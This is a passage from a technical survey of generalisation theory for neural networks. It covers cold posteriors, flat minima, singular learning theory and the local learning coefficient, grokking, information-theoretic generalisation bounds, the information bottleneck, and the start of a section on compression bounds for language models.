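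For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight in full. The method tends to underestimate volumes because its sample can miss a few directions that contain most of the volume, so the true probability may be much higher.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and pushed one of them to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its training data. That network generalised worse and had a smaller volume around it. This is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all good solutions. Bad solutions could each have a small volume around them and still fill more in total if there were enough of them.

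Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. Around a minimum, gradient descent removes variation in steep directions much faster than in shallow ones, so the weights are spread differently than they would be under the posterior. They find more plausible the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume.

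### Cold posteriors

If the posterior explained why networks generalise, averaging predictions over it should work well. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and others found that it often did worse than SGD. Their networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior by using a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w\mid S)\ \propto\ \big[p(S\mid w)\,P(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

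At $T=1$ this is the exact posterior. If one setting is twice as probable as another at $T=1$, it is 1,024 times as probable at $T=0.1$. The improvement from lowering $T$ below 1 is called the *cold-posterior effect*. It does not arise for guess and check with a uniform prior, where every setting that fits has the same probability at any temperature. Mingard's exponent $a$ acts like a temperature of $1/a$, although it applies to functions instead of weights.

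The exact posterior gives the best average predictions only if the prior and the likelihood are right, and researchers have questioned both. Wenzel and others suspected the prior, because each network drawn from it tended to put almost all images in a single class. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that the usual likelihood gives the labels too little weight. The creators of datasets such as CIFAR-10 kept only images with clear labels, which makes each label stronger evidence.

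Data augmentation is another possible cause, because altered copies of an image are not independent examples and the usual likelihood doesn't describe them correctly. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and others used a great deal of computation to sample the posterior much more accurately, and found that networks trained without augmentation did not need a cold posterior. They concluded that the earlier evidence was largely an artefact of augmentation.

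Lorenzo Noci and others showed in the same year that augmentation can produce the effect but is not necessary for it. Artificially strict data selection or a poor prior could also produce it, so they did not expect a single cause or a simple remedy. Yijie Zhang and others argued in 2024 that the common factor is underfitting, because a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only if the resulting posterior fits the data too loosely. On this account, the effect is evidence against the standard priors and likelihoods, not against Bayesian inference itself.

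## What does the geometry of solutions add?

The prior volume around a solution depends on how far its weights can move before the predictions get worse. Researchers first used this tolerance as a rough guide to generalisation. For Bayesian learners with enough data, a more exact theory of these volumes predicts the error itself rather than just a bound on it.

### Flat minima

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise well at *flat minima*, which lie in a large connected region of weight settings with almost the same training loss. Their argument, like the PAC-Bayes bounds, rests on the bits saved by not specifying every weight exactly. If a weight between 0 and 1 can be off by 0.05 without harm, specifying it takes about 3.3 bits, enough to pick one of ten equal intervals. If the tolerance is a hundred times smaller, specifying the weight takes about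 10 bits.

Later work often measured flatness by the curvature of the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such measures can change while the network's predictions stay the same. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number doesn't affect the output.

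For example, let a network with two positive weights compute $abx$ for positive inputs, and let its loss be $(ab-1)^2$. At a minimum, the two second derivatives of the loss add up to $2(a^2+b^2)$. This sum is 4 if both weights are 1, but about 200 if $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although both networks compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. The volume of the flat region is no better as a measure of flatness, because in this example the region is a strip of infinite area around the curve $ab=1$. Essentially every minimum of such a network has an infinite flat region, so all of them count as equally flat.

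A prior over the weights removes the infinite volumes, because its total probability is one, but it does not make curvature a reliable predictor of generalisation. Sharpness did well in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, but *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that sharp and flat models can both generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and others found that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling the weights correlated weakly or negatively with generalisation in transformers trained on large datasets.

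### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Moving along the curve $ab=1$ doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters give different predictions and every small change of parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. Neural networks are not regular, and the usual Gaussian approximations fail for them. Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for such models.

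The theory starts from the *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

$$F_n=-\ln p(S)=-\ln\int e^{-n\hat\ell(w)}\,P(w)\,dw .$$

Here $\hat\ell(w)$ is the average log loss on the $n$ training examples. Let $w^*$ be the best setting and $K(w)$ the amount by which the expected log loss of $w$ exceeds that of $w^*$. Compared with $w^*$, a setting $w$ contributes less to the integral by a factor of roughly $e^{-nK(w)}$, so only settings with $K(w)$ up to about $1/n$ matter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the prior probability of settings with $K(w)\le\epsilon$, the free energy is therefore about

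$$F_n\approx n\hat\ell(w^*)-\ln V(1/n).$$

In a regular model with $d$ weights, $K$ rises quadratically in every direction, so each weight has to be within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its best value. The volume $V(1/n)$ then shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$, and the penalty is $\frac d2\ln n$. Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, the volume for small $\epsilon$ is instead

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

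and the free energy is

$$F_n=n\hat\ell(w^*)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{terms that stay bounded}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. In a regular model $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. In a singular model $\lambda$ can be much smaller, and it depends on the function the model has to learn.

The learning coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Because the marginal likelihood is the product of successive predictive probabilities, the expected log loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy from adding that example. This increase exceeds the lowest achievable loss by $\lambda\ln(n+1)-\lambda\ln n$, or about $\lambda/n$. For large $n$, this is the excess loss itself, whereas earlier sections give only upper bounds on it.

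The generalisation gap, the difference between log loss on training data and on new data, is distinct from the excess loss. Plummer (2026) explains in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* that Watanabe's theory gives an expected gap of $2\nu/n$. The *singular fluctuation* $\nu$ is half the sum, over the training examples, of the variance of each example's log loss across the posterior. It equals $\lambda$ in regular models but can differ from it in singular ones.

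### A model with two weights

Suppose a linear network predicts $abx$, but the true output is pure noise that does not depend on $x$. The best prediction is then zero, and the excess loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$. Take $K(a,b)=a^2b^2$, with both weights uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$. A setting is nearly optimal if $|ab|\le\sqrt\epsilon$. If $|a|$ is at most $\sqrt\epsilon$, any $b$ will do. For larger $|a|$, $|b|$ can be at most $\sqrt\epsilon/|a|$. Adding up these cases gives the share of the square that is nearly optimal:

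$$V(\epsilon)=\sqrt\epsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\frac1\epsilon\Big).$$

So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, while a regular model with two weights has $\lambda=1$. The table compares three loss functions on the same square. The last column gives $\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ in nats for $n=10{,}000$ examples.

| Excess loss $K$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share of the square with $K\le 1/10{,}000$ | Leading penalty |
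|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ (regular) | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 9.2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 2.4 |
| $a^2b^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.3 |

For a product of powers like these, the highest power determines $\lambda$, and $m$ counts how many weights share that power. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 extends this to complicated models by guaranteeing a change of coordinates that turns any analytic $K$ into such products near its minima. This change of coordinates also distorts volumes, which affects $\lambda$, and is difficult to find for a particular network.

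Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that exact learning coefficients are known only in special cases, and derives upper bounds for others. For networks with one input, the bound equals the known values. For example, a network with one input, 100 tanh units, one output and no bias terms has 200 weights, but when the true function is zero, its learning coefficient is 5 instead of 100. With 10,000 examples, this reduces the leading penalty from 921 nats to about 44.

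If the true function needs ten such units and the network has 100 spare ones, $\lambda$ is at most 15, compared with 110 for a regular model of that size. The spare units add little to the penalty, much as they have little effect in the theorem about narrow teachers. Both results require that a small network can compute the true function.

### Measuring the coefficient around trained weights

A large network has many separate regions of good solutions, and Watanabe's formula applies to each one. Suppose one region has $\lambda=50$ and another has $\lambda=100$ but a log loss that is 0.01 nats per example lower. The posterior favours the simpler region until $0.01n$ exceeds $50\ln n$, at about $n=55{,}000$ examples, and then favours the more accurate one.

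*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a coefficient for a small ball around a single minimum. Roughly, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated loss is halved. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes only by a limited factor, so it affects $c$ but not $\lambda$. In the rescaling example, the minima at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both have a local learning coefficient of 1/2. This answers the objection to curvature, but only in the limit of tiny tolerances, since the volume at any fixed tolerance still depends on the coordinates. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the ball can lower the coefficient but never raise it, because a region's coefficient is the lowest of any point in it.

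To estimate the coefficient, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around the trained setting $w^*$ and record how much the loss rises. They sample from

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\hat\ell(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\ln n},$$

where the second term keeps the weights near $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[\hat\ell(w)]-\hat\ell(w^*)\big).$$

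This works because, when the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the excess loss $K$ has a density proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta K}$, and the mean of that density is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,620, so an average excess loss of 0.02 nats gives an estimate of about 92 for $\lambda$. The sampler takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull leaves $\lambda$ unchanged under suitable conditions.

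Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, allow a direct check of the estimates because Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact coefficients. The estimates matched these closely for networks with up to 100 million weights. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ hidden units, for which the theory gives $\lambda=\frac12r(200-r)$. For $r=100$ this is 5,000, half the value for a regular model also with 20,000 weights. The curve fitted to the estimates gives about 4,440.

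The estimator did worse on polynomials. These are regular models, so $\lambda$ should be half the number of coefficients, but Lakkapragada's estimates were lower, and lower still for narrower ranges of inputs. A likely reason is that the coefficients of high powers hardly affect the loss when the inputs are small. At a realistic sample size, the sampler moves freely along these coefficients, even though they count towards $\lambda$ in the limit of infinite data. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials become the same function on a limited range, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

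For ordinary networks, researchers can only compare estimates of the local learning coefficient with one another. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached near-zero training loss. This fits the theory, but the training settings could affect both the coefficient and test accuracy without one causing the other.

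### Grokking

Grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only later generalises, is a natural test because the data stay fixed while generalisation changes. If the memorising and generalising solutions have the same training loss, their free energies differ mainly by $\ln n$ times the difference in their coefficients $\lambda$. A lower $\lambda$ for the generalising solution would explain why the posterior favours it.

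In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden units that each square their input. Averaged over 100 runs, the coefficient, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak after the networks had memorised the training set, then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed. Curvature followed a similar path at first, but it rose again after the networks had generalised while the coefficient kept falling, so the two measures capture different things.

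Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficients, but these do not predict the fall. For this network, the formulas give about 80,900 for a typical generalising solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution. The comparison is uneven, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. They also warn that a trained network may have a lower coefficient than the generalising formula gives if it effectively uses fewer distinct units. To get below 27,100, it would have to use fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 units. Yet the measured final coefficient grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalised.

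The generalising solution's value is also nearly half the number of weights (81,408), so the theory gives this solution almost the same penalty as the regular formula does. The task has only 2,809 possible examples, so a theory for large $n$ may be uninformative here.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on a similar task, 168 grokked. The change in free energy had the expected relationship with the logarithm of the delay, but the fit was weak. In a second test on 60 very small networks, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified sudden changes in the loss. A wide network that memorised a wave also had a lower coefficient than a simple model that had learned the wave's frequencies, so a low coefficient is not a sign of generalisation when comparing different architectures.

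### Description length again

The idea that flat solutions need fewer bits has an exact counterpart in singular learning theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a code for a model and its data that gives shorter codewords to models that occupy more of the parameter space. The sender specifies the model only to a tolerance of about $1/n$, because $n$ examples do not justify more precision. Apart from bounded terms, the message is longer than one from a code based on the true distribution by $\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ nats, the same penalty as in the free energy.

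They tested the connection on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. At different stages of training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. The number of values at that point increased almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of training.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities generally rise during training and so would be correlated even without a direct connection. The theory also predicts a linear relationship for the number of bits per weight (the logarithm of the number of allowed values). Other forms of compression gave less regular results. With low-rank approximations of the weight matrices, for example, the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model.

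A bigger problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues themselves call these estimates unrealistic. Taken literally, a coefficient of 500 would mean that about 500 bits are enough to specify the largest model to within the 0.5 tolerance.

The sampling conditions help explain this. To keep sampling stable, the team set $n\beta$ to 30, far below the value the theory recommends. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means the sampled weights have a log loss 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained ones, so they are hardly close to a minimum. Each sampling run had only 100 or 200 steps, whereas Scherlis and Belrose say such samplers need many passes through the data to settle. Urdshals and colleagues reply that comparisons between stages of one model's training can still be meaningful if the settings stay the same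 and the errors roughly cancel. They offer the compression results as independent support for this assumption.

### From Bayesian theory to trained networks

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner as the amount of data grows, while gradient descent usually works on a fixed dataset. In 2017, however, Stephan Mandt and others showed that gradient descent with a constant step size can approximate sampling from a posterior under certain conditions. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and others studied a small model in which the loss fell and the local learning coefficient rose in steps, both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when SGD trained for longer. The theory explains the Bayesian case, but the match with SGD is so far only an observation.

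A more basic objection, which Joar Skalse raised in 2023, is that a preference for low coefficients does not explain why networks learn simple functions. It only restates that the model favours functions with a large volume of parameters. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ be a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and $f_2$ a table of random values. The model equals the random table at $w=0$, and the error near that point grows only as $w^{16}$, so the table has a learning coefficient of 1/16. The model equals the simple function at $w=1$, where the coefficient is 1/2. A Bayesian learner using this model would therefore need less evidence to settle on the random table than on the simple function.

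Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived, because a network's weights act more like a program's source code than a dial between two ready-made functions. They suspect that in such models a low coefficient may correspond to a short program, but this remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, it would not explain why photographs and their labels have accurate solutions with low coefficients.

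## Does the information a model keeps about its data limit its error?

A description length counts all the bits needed to specify a model. Many of a network's bits come from its random starting weights and the random order of its training batches. These bits cannot cause overfitting by themselves, because they contain no information about the training examples. Information-theoretic bounds therefore count only the bits of information that the trained weights contain about the training set.

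### A bound from mutual information

Let $P_{W\mid S}$ be the distribution of the learned weights $W$ after training on $S$, and let $P_W$ be its average over all training sets of the same size. The *mutual information* between the training set and the weights is

$$I(S;W)=\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W\mid S}\,\|\,P_W)\big].$$

It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data.

The bound came from a problem in data analysis. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) asked how misleading a result is if the analyst looks at the data before deciding what to report. For example, a researcher might measure 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and report the gene most strongly correlated with weight loss. The correlation will probably be smaller in a repeat study. If the noise in each candidate result is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average bias of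 the reported result is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the candidate results.

If an analyst picks the largest of 1,000 values that are pure noise, $I$ is $\ln 1{,}000$ nats. The bound is $3.7\sigma$, and the true average bias is about $3.2\sigma$. Picking one of the top 100 values at random instead lowers $I$ to $\ln 10$ nats, the bound to $2.1\sigma$ and the true average bias to about $1.8\sigma$.

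A learning algorithm also makes a choice after looking at the data, and its training error is the result it reports. Xu and Raginsky extended the bound to infinite model classes. For a loss between 0 and 1 and information in nats,

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal D}(W)-L_S(W)]\,\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}} .$$

With 50,000 examples, 1,000 nats of information limit the average gap to 10 percentage points.

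The proof follows the one for PAC-Bayes bounds. If the weights came from a different training set, independent of $S$, their error on $S$ would be an unbiased estimate of their true error. Replacing these independent weights with the ones actually trained on $S$ introduces one KL divergence, which is exactly $I(S;W)$.

Xu and Raginsky also derive an algorithm that trades training error against information. It draws weights with probability proportional to $P(w)\,e^{-\beta L_S(w)}$, where $P$ is a fixed prior and a larger $\beta$ gives the data more influence. The average gap between its training and test error is at most $\beta/2n$, however large the network. With $\beta=10{,}000$ and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. On random labels with ten classes, the average test error is 90%, so this algorithm would have an average training error of at least 80%. Ordinary training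 reaches zero training error on such labels, so it does not keep its information this low on every dataset.

### Why the information can be infinite

For a deterministic algorithm, the training set determines the weights completely, so $I(S;W)$ is the number of bits needed to write down $W$. If the weights vary continuously, this number is infinite. Even the average of $n$ real numbers has infinite mutual information with them.

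Computers round weights to finite precision, but this hardly helps. If the only known limit on the information is 32 bits per weight, the bound for the small Inception network allows a gap of about 1,900 percentage points.

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) describes a simpler failure that Raef Bassily and others discovered. A threshold classifier outputs 1 if a number is above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. The class of threshold classifiers has a VC dimension of one and is easy to learn. Yet for any algorithm that always returns a threshold consistent with its examples, a suitable data distribution can make the mutual information arbitrarily large.

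### At most one bit per example

Steinke and Zakynthinou solve this problem by asking how well an observer could recognise the training examples. The steps are as follows.

1. Draw $n$ pairs of examples, which together form $\tilde Z$.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example to train on. Call the list of tosses $U$.
3. Train on the $n$ chosen examples and leave the other $n$ unused.
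4. Show an observer all $2n$ examples and the trained weights, and measure how much the weights reveal about the coin tosses.

The result is the *conditional mutual information*, $\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\tilde Z)$. Since $n$ coin tosses contain $n$ bits, it is at most $n\ln 2$ nats. The unused examples exist only in the analysis, so training itself does not change. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal D}(W)-L_S(W)]\,\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[L_{\mathcal D}(W)]\le\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n\ln2}\ \text{ if the training error is always zero.}$$

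The proof again starts from the case where the weights are independent of the coin tosses. The two examples in any pair are then interchangeable, so the average difference between their losses is zero. The conditional mutual information limits how far the actual average difference can be from zero.

One threshold algorithm places its cut-off at the smallest training example labelled 1. The cut-off reveals that example exactly, so the algorithm's ordinary mutual information is infinite for continuous data. But its conditional mutual information is less than two bits, because the observer learns little about the other examples. With 1,000 training examples, the bound on its average error is 0.2%, while the true average error is at most about 0.1%.

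If the weights reveal every coin toss, the two bounds are 118% and 100%, so full memorisation makes both vacuous. Even a method that predicts well can have vacuous bounds. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Its "weights" are the training set, so its conditional mutual information is always the maximum.

Steinke and Zakynthinou also show that any class with VC dimension $d$ has an algorithm that minimises training error with a conditional mutual information of at most $d\ln n+2$. This result connects the framework to classical theory, but for networks whose VC dimension is in the millions, the bound is far above $n\ln 2$, so it gives no guarantee about their error.

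### Comparison with PAC-Bayes bounds

For any fixed prior $P$, the PAC-Bayes penalty $\mathrm{KL}(P_{W\mid S}\,\|\,P)$, averaged over training sets, equals $I(S;W)+\mathrm{KL}(P_W\,\|\,P)$. The mutual information is therefore the average penalty under the best possible prior, $P_W$, which nobody can compute because it depends on the unknown data distribution. A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require knowing that distribution, and it holds with high probability, whereas mutual-information bounds hold only on average (Perlaza and Zou, 2024, *The Method of Gaps*). An average can hide rare failures. For example, an algorithm that overfits completely in 1% of runs and ignores its data in the rest has only about 1% of the maximum conditional mutual information. A PAC-Bayes calculation can still give a rough upper limit on the mutual information of a real network. If the KL penalty of 5,144 nats that Dziugaite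 and Roy found for their first stochastic network is typical of training sets of 55,000 digits, the network's average generalisation gap is at most about 22 percentage points.

### Measuring only predictions or losses

Weights can contain information that has no effect on errors. One could hide the whole training set in the last digits of a network's weights while barely changing its predictions. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021), by Hrayr Harutyunyan and others, therefore measures how much information the predictions contain about the coin tosses. The weights usually contain more, because an observer can also use them to compute gradients for each example. The new bound applies even to methods without weights, such as nearest neighbours.

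Later versions use only the losses on each pair of examples, or only the difference between the two losses. Lu, Frey and colleagues review this progression in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026). Each quantity can be computed from the one before it, so it contains no more information and gives a bound at least as tight. These versions are also much easier to estimate, because one can work with a single coin toss and a few numbers at a time instead of millions of weights. Harutyunyan and others report that their estimates closely follow the actual gap in image-classification experiments.

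For an interpolating classifier, we can calculate exactly how much information the losses reveal. Suppose an observer sees only whether the classifier is right or wrong on each of two examples, one of which it trained on. It is always right on the training example. If it is wrong on the other, the observer learns which example it trained on, which is one bit of information, and if it is right on both, the observer learns nothing. Each pair therefore reveals, on average, a number of bits equal to the true error rate.

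The small Inception network in the random-label experiment interpolated its 50,000 training images, so we can apply this to its measured test errors. In the table, we treat those errors as averages over training sets.

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 14.25% | 90.22% |
| Information per pair | 0.14 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Total over 50,000 pairs | 7,100 bits | 45,100 bits |
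| General bound (square root) | 44% | vacuous |
| Bound for zero training error | 14.25% | 90.22% |

The last bound is exact, but only because the information was calculated from the test error, so it doesn't explain why that error is low. Lu and colleagues likewise describe a loss-based bound that characterises the gap exactly. Perlaza and Zou derive exact formulas of a different kind and present them as conceptual descriptions, not as shortcuts for calculating the error. To explain generalisation, one would have to show from the training procedure and the data that the losses contain little information, not just estimate that information after training.

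### Accurate learners that reveal their data

For some problems, accurate learners must reveal information about their data. The clearest examples come from *stochastic convex optimisation*, where the learner chooses a vector to minimise an average loss that is convex, or bowl-shaped. Under standard conditions, simple methods such as gradient descent can achieve an excess error of about $1/\sqrt n$ from $n$ examples, whatever the number of dimensions.

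Roi Livni showed in 2023 that, for some of these problems, the mutual information between a learner's output and its data must grow with the dimension if the learner is sufficiently accurate. In the same year, Mahdi Haghifam and others constructed a problem on which gradient descent generalises but bounds based on its losses do not shrink as the data grow. In 2024, Idan Attias and others proved that, for certain convex problems, a learner needs conditional mutual information of order $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach an excess error of $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is near $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, this is of order $n$, so the bound on the gap stays roughly constant as $n$ grows.

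A learner that averages its data shows why. Suppose each example is a vector $z$ with $d$ coordinates, each $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, and the loss of an answer $w$ is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2-w\cdot z$. The average of the training vectors has the lowest training loss. Its inner product with a training vector is about $1/n$, because that vector makes up one $n$th of the average. Its inner product with a new vector has a random sign and is typically about $1/\sqrt{nd}$ in size.

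With 1,000 examples and 64,000 coordinates, these values are 0.001 and 0.000125. An observer can therefore nearly always tell which vector in a pair the learner used, and the conditional mutual information is close to its maximum. Yet the average gap is only 0.001, because the trace each example leaves has a tiny effect on the loss.

### Discarding the traces

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that the information-theoretic approach can handle these cases if it is applied to a simplified model. They project the learned vector onto a few random directions and round the result. The original model's generalisation gap is at most a bound for the simplified model plus the average difference between the two models' gaps. Negrea and colleagues used surrogate models in much the same way to defend uniform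 convergence.

The simplification works because the counterexamples need very many dimensions, in one case a number that grows faster than $n^4$. A random projection to far fewer dimensions removes most of the traces while roughly preserving the inner products that determine the loss. On the convex counterexamples, the new bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas earlier bounds do not vanish. For a non-convex family of generalised linear problems, the new bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

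Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, because every learner has a simplified version that does not memorise and has a similar generalisation gap. But their condition compares only the two versions' gaps, not their accuracy. A model that ignores its data has an average gap of zero, so this result alone does not show that one can predict equally well without memorising.

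Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, shows that accuracy can force information even into the differences between losses. The theorem covers a class of linear predictors that includes regularised logistic regression, with at least about as many dimensions as examples. If such a learner is accurate on all distributions in a certain family, using about the smallest number of examples that makes this possible, then for some distribution in the family its loss differences reveal a number of bits proportional to $n$. If an observer sees these differences only with added noise of size $\tau$, the worst-case information is of order

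$$\frac{n}{1+(\tau/\epsilon)^2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the learner's excess error. Noise as large as the excess error therefore still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

Yueksel measured this for two kinds of regularised linear model trained on 50 to 3,000 examples, with 64 times as many dimensions as examples. Every estimate was between 0.89 and 0.92 bits per pair. For the averaging learner, standard bounds based on loss differences were at least 128 times the true gap with the smallest training set and 6,290 times with the largest. These bounds scale the information by the largest possible difference between two losses, although typical differences are much smaller.

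Scaling by the typical size of the differences gives a bound of the right order again. But the typical size alone also bounds the gap, and for the averaging learner it exceeded the gap by only 12–13%. On these problems the size of the differences explains the small gap, and measuring information adds nothing. The theorem does not cover the projected and rounded models of Sefidgaran and colleagues, and neither result establishes how much information a deep network's losses must contain.

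A model may also need to keep information about its data to answer correctly. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the information a model keeps into general rules, facts that the rules do not determine, and *excess memorisation*, a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. In their simplest setting, a few true claims are chosen at random from many plausible ones, and the model scores each claim. If the scores contain $R$ nats of information per fact about which claims are true, a model that accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction $e^{-R}$ of the false ones. Accepting no more than one false claim in 1,000 therefore takes about ten bits per fact. A learner that discarded this information to tighten a generalisation bound would be worse at telling true claims from false ones.

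### The information bottleneck

A separate theory concerns the information that a hidden layer keeps about each input, not what the weights keep about the training set. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and others proposed the *information bottleneck*, which seeks a representation $T$ of an input $X$ that retains information about the label $Y$ but little else. It minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of information about the label.

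In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied this idea to small tanh networks with 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate both kinds of information during training, they divided each unit's output range into 30 bins. The layers first gained information about the labels, then slowly lost information about the inputs. They attributed this second phase, called *compression*, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that compression helps explain why deep networks generalise.

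Andrew Saxe and others challenged all these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). In their experiments, compression largely disappeared when they replaced tanh units with ReLUs. It still occurred in tanh networks trained without random batches, so it did not depend on that randomness. Some networks also generalised without compressing, and others compressed without generalising well.

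The measured compression came mainly from the binning. Suppose a tanh unit receives an input spread evenly between −1 and 1. If its weight is 1, its outputs cover about 23 of the 30 bins, and the binned output contains about 4.5 bits of information about the input. If its weight grows to 100, about 98% of the outputs fall into the two end bins, and the estimated information drops to about 1.2 bits. But different inputs still give different outputs, so the unit has not lost any information. With continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite at both weights.

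Later work supported a geometric version of the idea. In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and others added noise to the hidden units, which makes their information about the input finite, and found that compression happened when inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. In a 2020 review, Bernhard Geiger likewise concluded that the reported compression is often geometric and depends on how researchers estimate the information. Saxe and others had also found that networks can discard irrelevant parts of an input even when the total information about the input does not fall.

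Compressing inputs does not by itself guarantee generalisation. A network that has memorised random labels for ten classes outputs a label containing at most 3.3 bits about the image, yet it is wrong on 90% of new images. In 2023 Kenji Kawaguchi and others proved a bound that adds the information a layer keeps about the input beyond the label to the information the layer's weights contain about the training set. The second term accounts for memorisation, but it brings back the problem of estimating the information in millions of weights.

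## Can compressed size certify that large language models generalise?

The compression bounds for image classifiers use the size of the network's compressed file as their penalty. This size is easy to measure, whereas the information a network's weights contain about their training set is hard to estimate. Researchers have since adapted the bounds to large language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text before it.

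### How language models differ from image classifiers

Many language models are not overparameterised. *Compute-optimal* training, which aims for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, uses about 20 training tokens per weight. Specifying a random token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits, so specifying 20 takes 312 bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a language model can store at most about 4 bits per weight. A compute-optimal model could therefore memorise only about 1% of a training set of random tokens. By contrast, the small Inception network had about 33 weights for each random label it memorised.

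Training also often uses each token only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the model's loss on a batch, measured before it trains on that batch, is a fair estimate of its loss on new text.

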